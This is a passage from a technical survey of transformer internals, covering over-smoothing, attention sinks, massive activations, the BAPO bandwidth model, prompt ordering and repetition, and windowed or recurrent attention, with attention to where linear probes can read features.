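Theory therefore leaves both outcomes open for trained models. Wu and colleagues found that token vectors in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT kept full rank, but their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose with depth. Dovonon and colleagues found more variation between models. Several image models became smoother with depth and one became less smooth, while the smoothness of a small BERT trained on text rose and fell.

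*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) examined larger language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B). It measured separately how each head's weights and its attention change the similarity between tokens. On average, the value and output weights made tokens less alike, and attention then made them slightly more alike than they had been at the start. Replacing the real attention pattern with a uniform one raised the similarity considerably.

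They also derived conditions on a head's weights under which denser attention raises or lowers similarity. About half of the heads met the condition for raising it, and few met the one for lowering it. The analysis covers one attention step at a time and leaves out the MLPs, so it doesn't measure the total effect across a model. It is still the most direct evidence that the concentrated attention of trained models limits mixing, and that the residual stream and the value weights would not be enough to limit it by themselves.

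However, the high cosine similarities measured between token vectors show only that the vectors lie in a narrow range of directions, not that they have lost what distinguishes them. Suppose two tokens share a component of length 3 and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is 0.9, yet each token's own component is intact.

### What happens as the text gets longer

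Over-smoothing is an effect of depth. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) distinguishes it from the collapse that can occur within a single attention layer as the context grows. Context length also affects the attention weights and the final vector.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention can't stay sharp forever. Suppose that a head's scores always lie within a range of width δ. The most attention that one token can get is when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest:

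largest weight = e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

If δ is fixed, this goes to zero as the number of tokens n grows. Veličković and colleagues also proved that such a δ exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary, because a finite set of input vectors keeps every later vector, and therefore every score, bounded.

How soon this matters depends on δ. They measured δ for every head in Gemma 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. By the formula above, a head with the average δ, 5.82, can give at most 8% of its attention to any one of 4,000 tokens, and about 0.3% to one of 100,000. A head with the largest δ, 32.74, could give nearly all its attention to one token in any text of practical length. Attention must therefore disperse in every head as the text grows without limit, but some heads will be affected at much shorter lengths than others.

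Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they doubled the size of the set. In Gemma 2B, attention in the first layer also spread out as they asked for the maximum of longer lists of numbers. Sharper attention requires larger query and key weights, which encourage overfitting. As a stopgap, they adjust the softmax's temperature when the model runs, which sharpens attention without retraining.

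Representational collapse concerns two prompts instead of two tokens. Barbero and colleagues proved in 2024 that if one prompt is a copy of another with its last token repeated, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow. For example, the average of a string of ones is always one, so the average doesn't depend on how many there are. Position encodings can preserve that information, but the theorem assumes that their effect fades to nothing with distance. The rotary encodings in Llama and Gemma don't exactly satisfy this assumption, because they rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and a rotation doesn't fade. Whether real models collapse therefore has to be measured.

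Barbero and colleagues measured this effect in Gemma 7B. They asked the model how many ones were in a string, once with an extra one at the end and once without, and compared the last-layer representations. At about 50 digits, the difference was already near machine precision, the smallest difference the number format can register. With random digits instead of repeated ones, the difference still tended to shrink, but more slowly. Formats with fewer bits, which companies use to run models faster, would make the two prompts' representations identical at shorter lengths.

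When Barbero and colleagues asked the model to copy a long string of ones, the representations collapsed, but adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. This suggests that long runs of identical tokens cause the collapse more than length itself does. Ordinary prose has few such runs, so logs, tables of numbers and text from a model stuck in a loop are more likely to cause it.

Because of the causal mask, the result also applies to neighbouring positions within a single prompt, which matters for probes. If a prompt ends with the same token twice, the next-to-last position can't receive anything from the last one, so its vector equals the final vector of the prompt without the repetition. When the final vectors of the two prompts become indistinguishable, so do the last two vectors of the longer prompt. Barbero and colleagues (2025) used this version to connect the two kinds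 of collapse. If the distance from the mean is below Δ/2, the vectors at the last two positions can't be more than Δ apart, so rank collapse implies representational collapse. The reverse doesn't hold, because two neighbouring vectors can merge while the others stay varied.

### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

In most trained language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a special start token with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

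Real attention sinks slow the mixing that makes tokens alike. A sink's value vector is small, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing, and the residual connection carries the token's old vector forward. The head is then close to a no-op, an operation that leaves its input unchanged. The two-token example leaves out both the small value vector and the residual connection, so its tokens would become identical after one layer if the second gave all its attention to the first.

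The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, described in the previous section, works this way. Barbero and colleagues (2025) found that, of the tokens in the head's input, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. The head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

They argue that models learn sinks to limit mixing. Bigger models and longer training texts allow more mixing, so both should lead to more sinks. To test this, they measured how many heads in three Llama 3.1 models gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the 8B model (32 layers), 73% in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78% in the 405B model (126 layers). The models also differ in width and number of heads, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. It also covers only the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. By the formula above,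 a head needs a score spread of only about 5.5 to give 80% of its attention to one of 64 tokens, but about 9.7 for one of 4,000, so the percentages may not hold for long contexts.

The test of context length was better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training sequences. Almost no sinks formed at length 128, but they were much more common in models trained on longer sequences. The models had similar validation losses.

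Most of the evidence that sinks slow mixing comes from removing the start token. In Gemma 7B, removing it made the effect of the one-word edit from the previous section spread much further and made the attention patterns smoother. Barbero and colleagues also gave the model increasingly long sums. The final vectors lay closer to their mean without the start token than with it, and this difference grew with the length of the sum.

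The smoother attention in Gemma without its start token could be a symptom of a model that has stopped working properly, as well as a direct result of losing the sink. In one of Barbero and colleagues' own small models, which always had the start token first during training, removing it cut the share of sink heads from 91% to 0.05%, with a lower threshold of 30% attention, and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The start token itself isn't special, since models trained without a fixed one put their sink on whatever token came first and had about the same loss.

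### Other explanations of sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes sinks at least partly to the softmax. The attention weights must sum to one, even when a head has no useful token to attend to, and the excess weight goes to the sink. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid that doesn't normalise the weights removed the sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

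This fits well with the account from mixing. A head needs a sink to do nothing because of the softmax, and the danger of mixing is one possible reason why doing nothing is useful. But a head might also do nothing because its function isn't needed at most tokens, as with the apostrophe head. Sink counts can't distinguish between these two reasons.

Gladia Research Group proposes that the causal mask produces sinks. Multiplying causal attention matrices moves weight towards the first tokens, and gradients follow the same paths during training, so the model learns to attend there. On this view, sinks indicate healthy communication between tokens. The sigmoid models are a problem for this explanation because they have the same mask but no sinks. The models trained at length 128 are also a problem for it. The mask may well determine where a sink forms, but it doesn't seem to be enough to produce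 one.

Another line of work starts from massive activations, a handful of values in the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. They occur in a few tokens, usually including the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they appear and disappear. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in layer 2 adds the huge values, the residual stream carries them forward, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them with values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers.

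These values matter because each attention and MLP step starts by normalising its input, which means dividing the vector by its length and multiplying it by the square root of its number of dimensions. A vector of 4,096 numbers of about size 1 has a length of 64, so normalisation leaves it roughly unchanged. If one of the numbers is 1,000 instead, the length is about 1,002, and normalisation shrinks all the others to about 6% of their size. Every later layer then receives almost the same vector at that position whatever the text is about, which gives heads a stable key to attend to.

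Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations while keeping the sinks, and also suppressed the sinks, without making the model worse at predicting text. They conclude that the two occur together because most current models normalise before each step. Like Barbero and colleagues, they found that sinks depend on the lengths of the training texts, but they think sinks serve to bias some heads towards nearby tokens. Since models can do without sinks, the claim that sinks are necessary looks too strong unless something else limits mixing in their place.

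Researchers are still studying where the huge values come from. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they arise abruptly in one layer, and that their direction then stays stable, which makes the token representations less diverse. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and instead identifies a gating channel that makes the MLP produce massive activations when the channel's value passes a threshold.

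Súkeník and colleagues raise another objection to the idea that attention sinks exist to limit mixing. A head in which every token attends only to itself also stops tokens from communicating, so preventing over-smoothing can't explain why models use a sink instead. If a head counts as diagonal when at least 40% of attention is on the token itself, diagonal heads make up 6% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B.

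They argue that a sink needs less weight than a diagonal pattern. Training usually penalises large weights, and in a simple case with T tokens plus a start token, the penalty on the query and key weights grows with √(T + 1) for a sink and with T + 1 for a diagonal pattern. For 99 tokens, these values are 10 and 100. The diagonal pattern needs more weight because its head must distinguish every token from every other, while a sink only has to make one token stand out. The diagonal head also gives each token an update from its own value. If that update is useful, a model with a sink has to produce it in the MLP, which adds to the weight penalty. The proofs cover one block with one head, and the full comparison does not yet extend to rotary encodings.

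They also proved that, under conditions they verified in trained models, a head can output exactly zero only by attending to the sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks in which a head acts only after a trigger. Súkeník and colleagues object that its proof requires that any pair of tokens that appears somewhere in a text can also appear at the second and third positions.

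Both results concern the standard softmax, and some newer designs give heads another way to do nothing. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which Gladia Research Group mentions as having sinks in a different form, adds a learned number b to each head's softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₜ exp(sᵢₜ))

where sᵢⱼ is the score that position i gives to position j. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, so no token has to absorb the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. As Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, recount, the gate's inventors tried thirty placements in language models and found that one on the attention output removed the sinks.

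Liu and colleagues added the same gate to a transformer for graphs. After 16 layers, the gated network kept 73% of the initial diversity of its node vectors, and the ungated one kept 51%. This is direct evidence that an off switch slows over-smoothing. But Liu and colleagues expect graphs to gain more than text does, because a molecule has no natural token to use as a sink. In *ParaFormer*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) also consider text transformers relatively immune to over-smoothing, but for a different reason. Smoothing removes sharp differences between neighbours, and they think text depends on these differences less than some graphs do.

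### What mixing does to a probe's scores

If two positions have similar vectors, a linear probe must give them similar scores. For a probe with weights w,

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x − y‖

so the distance between the vectors limits the difference between the scores. Where mixing has brought neighbouring positions together, their scores will be correlated, and twenty high scores in a row may amount to much less than twenty independent pieces of evidence. This follows from the mathematics, but none of these studies ran a probe to see how large the effect is. Neighbouring tokens also tend to belong to the same sentence and topic, so their scores would be correlated even without any over-smoothing.

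Depth might also reduce the differences between a probe's scores within a text, though the evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues found that cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth in the models they measured, but part of that rise may come from a component that all tokens share. A shared component adds the same amount to every score, so the probe's constant b can absorb it. Only the loss of each token's own component would harm the probe, and cosine similarity can't show how much of that has occurred. It would be more useful to compare the spread of a probe's scores within a text with the noise in those scores at each layer.

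The evidence is firmer for sink positions, which are a separate problem. Sun and colleagues measured the extreme values directly, and Barbero and colleagues measured the small value vectors, though only in one head. The problem also follows from the causal mask when every prompt begins with the same start token. That position can attend only to itself, so at each layer its vector is the same for every prompt, and a probe there can't detect anything about the text. Massive activations can also occur at a few other tokens. A probe that reads the raw residual stream in the middle layers may give such a token an extreme score only because its vector has such a large norm, and not because of anything in the text.

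## How much can pass from one part of the text to another

A single activation vector can't hold a long text. A residual stream vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry 17 bits, so the vector has room for at most 3,855 arbitrary tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens can carry 1.7 million bits, about 26 times the vector's capacity. Ordinary prose carries fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable.

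This limit applies to one position, but a language model caches the keys and values of every earlier position, in every layer, to avoid recomputing them. With 32 layers and keys and values as wide as the stream, the cache holds about 4.2 million bits for each position. Many models share keys and values between heads, which makes the cache several times smaller. If a phone number appears on the third page of a long document, the vector at the end may have no trace of it, while the positions on page three still hold it. If the next line requires the number, attention can retrieve it from those positions. A probe at the end would therefore miss the number even though the model can still use it.

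Some features, such as whether most of 200 reviews are positive, depend on many parts of the text and have no single original position. Each review's sentiment may be intact at its own position, but the model still has to combine the sentiments of all 200. Its ability to do so depends on how much a later position can draw from the earlier text when computing one answer. We can measure this bandwidth in bits or in attended tokens.

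### A model with two limits

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, proposed a formal model that counts both, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It cuts the input x₁…xₙ after some position k into a prefix and a suffix, and limits what can cross the cut. Its output is

h( f(x₁…xₖ), G, xₖ₊₁…xₙ, k )

The prefix oracle *f* reads only the prefix and sends *a* bits. It represents everything a transformer computes at the earlier positions, which cannot depend on later tokens. The attention function *g* takes one prefix token at a time, along with its position, the cut *k* and the whole suffix, and either selects the token or doesn't. The set *G* holds up to *b* selected tokens with their positions. If *g* selects more than *b*, *G* may contain any *b* of them. The suffix oracle *h* receives the *a* bits, *G*, the suffix and *k*, and produces the answer.

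An (a, b)-BAPO solves a problem only if its output is correct for every input, every cut from k = 1 to k = n − 1, and every permitted G. The cut can fall anywhere because information has to cross every boundary in the text on its way to the last position. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard if the bandwidth has to grow with input length.

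### Easy and hard problems

INDEX is the task of returning the item at a given position in a list, with the position number at the end. That number is always in the suffix, so g can use it to select the one matching prefix token. If the item is in the suffix, h already has access to it. INDEX therefore needs one attended token and no bits from f, which makes it a (0, 1) problem.

Without attention, f would have to send the entire list, because any item might be the one wanted. Checking whether two n-bit strings are equal would also take n bits without attention, but a (1, 1)-BAPO can do it. A single mismatch shows that the strings differ, so g only has to find one, and f's bit indicates whether any mismatch lies entirely in the prefix.

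Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one pass from left to right. If the machine has |Q| states, f can send the state it reaches at the end of the prefix, and h can run the machine from that state on the rest of the string. This takes log₂|Q| bits, rounded up, and no attention. Checking whether a string has an even number of ones needs only two states, so one bit is enough at any length.

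MAJORITY asks whether a string has more ones than zeros. To solve it, f has to send a count, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 8 bits for a string of 200. Schnabel and colleagues proved that no BAPO can solve MAJORITY if the number of bits grows more slowly than log n, even if it can also attend to n^0.99 tokens. Attending to some of the tokens doesn't determine how many of the others are ones, and those others decide the answer when the numbers of ones and zeros are close.

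In REACHABILITY, the input is a list of one-way links between nodes, followed by a question about whether a path leads from node s to node t. The proof that it is hard uses collisions, where f sends the same message for two different graphs. Three separate chains of links can be reconnected at one step in six ways, giving six different graphs. If f sends two bits, it has only four possible messages, so at least two of the graphs get the same message. Those two graphs differ in where some starting node leads, so there is a pair s and t with a path in one and no path in the other. When the question is about that pair, h receives the same bits and the same suffix for both graphs, so it gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong.

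Attention could break the tie by fetching one of the links that differ, but g selects each link using only that link and the question, and a link in the middle of a chain doesn't show which starting node leads to it. The full proof uses graphs large enough that, for every possible question, links common to all of them can fill the b places in G. The number of bits needed also grows quickly, from 22 to distinguish all the ways to reconnect 10 chains to 525 for 100 chains. For a graph with m links, Schnabel and colleagues showed that a BAPO fails if its bits grow more slowly than m^(1/3) log m and its attended tokens more slowly than m^(1/3). They suspect the true requirement is higher.

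### Tests on language models

Schnabel and colleagues tested larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, without reasoning, on 100 random instances of each problem at each of four lengths from 6 to 200. The hard problems were MAJORITY, REACHABILITY and MATCH3, which asks whether any two numbers in a list add up to zero with a given third. At length 200, no model did better than guessing on any of them. Most models stayed accurate at every length on INDEX, EQUALITY and MATCH2, which asks whether any one number in a list adds up to zero with a given second.

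The MAJORITY lists were split as evenly as possible, with 101 items against 100 in the longest lists, so the result doesn't mean that these models would miss a lopsided majority.

Two further tests used more realistic material. In the first, the models read collections of hotel reviews. They had to either find the single negative review, a task that resembles INDEX, or decide whether most reviews were positive. A small language model had confirmed the sentiment of each review beforehand, so the individual reviews were easy to judge. In the second test, the models read Python code with two chains of assignments, such as x0 = x6 and x3 = x0, and had to decide whether a variable ended up as "a" or "b". The models were much more accurate at finding the negative review than at the other two tasks.

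The code test is less closely tied to the theory, because its prompt named the variable before the code, while the collision proof relies on a question that comes after the graph. Following the assignments may still take a lot of bandwidth, since a later line can refer to any earlier variable, but this proof doesn't show that it does. The MAJORITY prompts also put the instruction first, but this still fits the theory, because f may depend on the task. A model could have started counting at the first item, so a late question can't explain the failure.

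Those models are from 2024. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three hard problems with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on 500 instances at each length. With reasoning turned off, the model's accuracy on them fell to about chance by 101 items, but it was still nearly perfect at the BAPO-easy problems of finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two strings were equal. With reasoning on, it solved the hard problems almost perfectly, which agrees with a theorem that written reasoning can replace bandwidth. Newer models may stay accurate at greater lengths in a single step, but the difference between easy and hard problems was still present in GPT-5.2.

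The experiments don't match the theory perfectly. The 2024 models did poorly on DISJOINTNESS, an easy problem that asks whether two sets have no element in common. On UNIQUE and SETDIFF, whose difficulty grows with the vocabulary, accuracy fell less than on the other hard problems. Schnabel and colleagues attribute the first result to position encodings and suggest that the second arose because longer lists are a poor substitute for a larger vocabulary. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known.

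### How BAPO differs from a transformer

MAJORITY at length 200 needs 8 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold 65,536 bits, so lack of space in the vector can't be why these models fail. Schnabel and colleagues use the term "effective bandwidth" for how much a model can communicate accurately. They write that they don't know why it is so low, and that low bandwidth might even help models generalise.

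One possible cause is that averaging leaves only a small difference between the two answers. A head that attends equally to all 201 items can output the share of ones, which is 0.5025 for a narrow majority and 0.4975 for a narrow minority. Later layers must preserve and amplify this difference of 0.005. The representational collapse that Barbero and colleagues measured on strings of ones suggests that such differences can easily get lost. None of the BAPO experiments measured activations, so this explanation remains a guess. Probing for the running count at each item and at the last position could show whether the model fails to compute the count, computes it but later loses it, or has it and doesn't use it.

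In BAPO, f, g and h can compute anything. A problem that is hard in BAPO would therefore be at least as hard if their computation were limited, but a real model may lack the computation needed to solve a problem that is easy in BAPO.

BAPO, for example, assumes that every token comes with its exact position, which makes INDEX trivial. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, asked models for the 25th name in a list of 50, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got it right only 21% of the time. The names weren't numbered, so the model had to work out their places. Schnabel and colleagues wrote each item's place number next to it in their INDEX prompts, so a head could find the item by matching the number.

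In BAPO, g evaluates each prefix token with access to the entire suffix, whereas a transformer's query comes from a single position. But g is otherwise more restricted, because it selects only raw tokens, and only once, while a transformer's heads can attend to the results of earlier layers. These restrictions seem to rule out induction, which trained models do well. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by finding the latest earlier copy of the current token and copying what came after it. In BAPO, g can't identify the latest of several copies once G is full, and it can't check which token came just before the one it is evaluating.

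Schnabel and colleagues therefore studied a version in which g gives scores and attention runs several times in a row. Two rounds are enough for the induction task, but MAJORITY, REACHABILITY and MATCH3 stay hard for any fixed number of rounds. With more rounds, though, the failures may begin only on longer inputs. A model with dozens of layers might follow a path of five links in a single pass, and the theorem doesn't specify an input length at which it must fail.

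Tomlinson and colleagues found a more serious flaw in the original definition. If the input contains the same text twice, then wherever the cut falls, either the prefix or the suffix contains a complete copy. Since f and h have unlimited computational power, whichever one sees that copy can solve the problem, and f needs to send only one bit. A BAPO could then answer any yes-or-no question about the text, including questions that no computer program can answer. Their corrected version requires that a BAPO with the same bandwidth, using f as its own prefix oracle, can compute f. This fixes the flaw, and the problems earlier classified as easy or hard keep their classifications.

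### Question last and question first

Nothing a transformer computes at one position can depend on a question that comes later in the text. This is the most useful part of BAPO for deciding where to place a probe, and also the least speculative.

The table uses three short reviews, "Lovely room. Noisy street. Great staff.", and the question "Are most positive?" It lists where each feature can be read when the question comes last and when it comes first.

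| Feature | Reviews, then question | Question, then reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The second review is negative | from the second review onwards | from the second review onwards |
| Two of the three reviews are positive | from the third review onwards | from the third review onwards |
| The prompt asks about the majority | only from "most" in the question onwards | from "most" onwards, so at every review |
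| The answer to the question is yes | only from "positive" in the question onwards | from the third review onwards |

If the question comes last, the vectors at the three reviews are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about the majority or about the staff. They can contain a tally of positive reviews only if the model computes one regardless of the question. If the question comes first, the model can compute the tally only when it is needed. In either order, the vectors at the third review can't depend on whether a fourth follows, so a "yes" there is provisional.

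Experiments have mostly found that models answer less accurately when the question comes first, even though more features are reachable at the reviews in that order. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage after them, which is close to what the models scored with no passage.

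Ok and Lee attribute this to the position of the options. If the options come before the passage, their vectors cannot contain information about how well each one fits it, so the model has to compare them at the last position. The models still had access to the options and could repeat them about 95% of the time. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to explain much, because five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 3 points.

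The most direct test of this explanation was to run each prompt in both orders and copy the options' vectors from the passage-first run into the passage-last run. Average accuracy rose by 6 points. It rose by 17 points for Qwen3-4B but fell by almost 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The copied vectors may already contain the model's choice of answer, so the gain shows that later positions use the information in these vectors, but not that the missing comparison was the only problem.

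Their other evidence is uneven. Blocking attention from the options to the passage in the passage-first order reduced accuracy to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% for the passage-last order, where the options also have no access to the passage, so the blocking must have disrupted something else as well. Ok and Lee also report no gap between the orders for models such as BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions. But those models scored about 22% on four-option questions, no better than guessing, so a change of order had no real accuracy to reduce. Flan-T5 is a better comparison because it also reads the prompt in both directions and its larger versions answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Its average gap was only 2.3 points.

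This explanation neglects that the passage's tokens can attend to the question and the options when the passage comes last. The tokens of a sentence in the passage could therefore, in principle, encode that the sentence supports option B, and the last position would only have to retrieve that information. The low accuracy suggests that these models make little use of this route.

Research on images supports this interpretation. Vision-language models represent an image as a series of positions, one for each patch, in the same sequence as the text. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors at these positions with those for the image alone. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question before it. A question after the image can't have changed these vectors, so the change in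 that case came from a system prompt at the start. With the question first, some patches also moved towards words from the question, such as "chase" for a picture of a running boy, so the question had clearly reached the image positions. On a difficult benchmark, however, the model scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. Three of the four other models they tested also did worse with the question first, and for Gemma 3 27B the order made no real difference.

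Abhinandan and colleagues then cut the last position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, on 250 yes-or-no items. With the question last, cutting attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and cutting attention to the image had no effect. With the question first, cutting attention to the question had almost no effect, and cutting attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. When the question comes after the image, its tokens can take in information from the image and pass it on, so the model can answer without attending to the image from the last position. The effects are small, and the model got only about 58% of these items right before any cuts, but cutting attention to random text of the same size changed accuracy by less than one point.

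The order of the prompt therefore affects where a probe can find features, as well as which features are reachable. When the question comes last, its tokens are a good place to look for what the model has taken from the text. Putting the question first can make features related to it readable throughout the text, while the model uses them poorly in its answer.

### Giving the text twice

Repeating the prompt gets around the restriction, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. Leviathan and colleagues tested this on seven commercial models with reasoning turned off. Repetition did significantly better in 47 of the 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worse in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content. The gain was larger when the answer options came before the question.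 On the list of 50 names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%, presumably because the second copy of the names came after the request for the 25th.

These gains are large, but much smaller than the original BAPO definition would allow, because under that definition a second copy makes every problem easy. Repeating a long text also takes a lot of memory and computation, since it doubles the cache and roughly quadruples the work of attention while the model reads the prompt. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from their context, and keeps most of the benefit with 59% of the cache that full repetition needs.

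A second copy of the text also lets a word's vector contain features that depend on later words. If "The film was long but I loved it" appears twice, the second "film" comes after the first "loved", so its vector can contain the writer's opinion of the film. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) uses this to label individual tokens, and finds that accuracy improves with each additional copy. Earlier work on tasks that need only one vector for a whole text had found no benefit beyond the second copy.

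This could help identify which words in a document a verdict applies to. It is less suitable for monitoring, because the second copy changes the computation. A probe that succeeds at the second "film" detects something the model computed after processing the whole sentence, and the model may never compute it at any position when the sentence appears only once.

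## How windowed, sparse and compressed attention changes the routes

Many models from 2025 and 2026 no longer let every position attend to all earlier ones in every layer, because caching the keys and values for a long text takes a lot of memory. Most of their layers attend only to nearby tokens, to a small selection of tokens, or to a compressed record of the text. With fewer edges in the attention graph, a distant fact may become readable only in later layers, or only after other positions have passed it on.

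### Layouts in current models

The simplest restriction is a sliding window, which lets a position attend only to the last W tokens, including itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five windowed layers for every global layer, or four in the smallest model. A global layer can attend to the whole text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, list windows of 1,024 tokens for the larger Gemma 4 models and 512 for the two smallest. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested in *Thinking Outside the Box*, has three windowed layers for every global layer, with a window of 2,048 tokens.

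DeepSeek's models learn which tokens to attend to. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens for each position, and attention covers only the highest-scoring ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries, then selects among those entries.

Other models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which pass a fixed-size state from token to token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. The design in *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) keeps detail for nearby tokens and gives access to distant text through special summary tokens.

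The table compares how a fact 10,000 tokens back can get to the current position.

| Layout | What the position receives from | Layers needed | What must carry the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | every earlier position | 1 | nothing in between |
| Windows of 1,024 only | the last 1,024 positions | at least 10 | at least 9 positions in between |
| Windows and global layers | both of the above, in different layers | 1, if it is global | nothing in between |
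| Learned selection | the highest-scoring positions | 1, if the indexer selects the source | nothing, or a selected position |
| Merged or summary entries | entries that each cover several tokens | 1 | the entry |
| Recurrent layer | a state updated at every token | 1 | the state |

### Relaying a fact through windows

A layer with window W can move information forward by at most W − 1 positions. *LT2* (2026) proves by induction that T such layers reach back exactly T(W − 1) positions. With a window of 1,024, nine layers reach back 9,207 tokens and ten reach back 10,230, so the model needs ten layers to reach a fact 10,000 tokens back. Graph networks with too few layers also can't reach distant information, a failure called under-reaching.

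In a model with exactly ten layers, the fact can fall behind the fastest possible route by only 230 positions in total. After five layers, for example, it must have reached a position between 4,885 and 5,115 tokens after its source. A probe might also find it at an earlier position in that layer, but from there it could not reach the end by the last layer. The windows cut the number of routes from about 3 × 10³⁰ to 6 × 10¹⁵.

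A single global layer removes the need for relays, but the layers before it still have a limited reach. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, every fifth layer is global. The four windowed layers before the first global one reach back only 2,044 tokens in total, so a probe in those layers can't detect a fact 3,000 tokens back.

Trained models may not use relays, even when the architecture allows them. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) distinguished the theoretical reach of stacked windows from the context a model uses in practice, because using several hops is harder to learn.

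DeLise and Cromelin tested this by limiting the caches of five models to the latest 512 positions. At each step they dropped the oldest position but kept the vectors already computed for the remaining positions. Each prompt contained a secret code, followed by filler about things like trees and weather, and then a question asking for the code. The models chose among four answers, so guessing would get 25%.

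When the code had only just left the cache, Muse Glimmer got 100% right, Mistral 7B 97%, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, and two Qwen2.5 models 47% and 32%. Most of the question's tokens could still attend to the code at that distance, so they may have passed it to the last token. In a version with a longer definition of the code, which put the code ten tokens outside the final window, Muse Glimmer got 96%, Mistral 89% and Llama 56%, while the Qwen models were near chance. The question is only about ten tokens long, so nearly all of it came after the code had left the cache, and unrelated filler words must have carried the code forward.

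Muse Glimmer and Mistral 7B are also the only two of the five models designed with sliding windows, which suggests that models learn to relay information when trained with windows. But a comparison of five models that also differ in size and training data can't establish this. The test needs only one relay, so it provides no evidence about nine relays in a row.

There is some evidence that long chains of relays carry little information when a model has a shorter route. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model with a 128-token window in every layer and global attention in all but the first two. To rebuild the windowed keys and values of the upper 20 layers exactly, DeepSeek would have to reprocess the last 2,560 tokens of a prompt. It reprocesses only the last 128 and reports a negligible effect on response quality. DeepSeek also simulated this shortcut during later training,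 so the model may have learned not to depend on the longer chains.

### Recurrent layers and global layers

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write one common recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, as

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

with output Sₜqₜ at position t. The state S is a matrix that stores values under keys. If the key has length one and α and β are both 1, the first term erases whatever the state held under that key, and the second stores the new value there. A smaller α makes everything in the state fade. At 0.999 per token, less than 0.005% of a stored value is left after 10,000 tokens. The recurrent layers in AliceAI have a separate decay for each row of the state, so some contents can last longer than others.

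One recurrent layer can in principle carry a fact any distance, but everything it retains has to fit in its state. Each head of the Gated DeltaNet models that Qiao and colleagues trained has a 46-by-46 state, which can return at most 46 unrelated values exactly. A probe on the residual stream receives only what the current query retrieves from the state, so the state may contain a fact that no such probe can read at any position.

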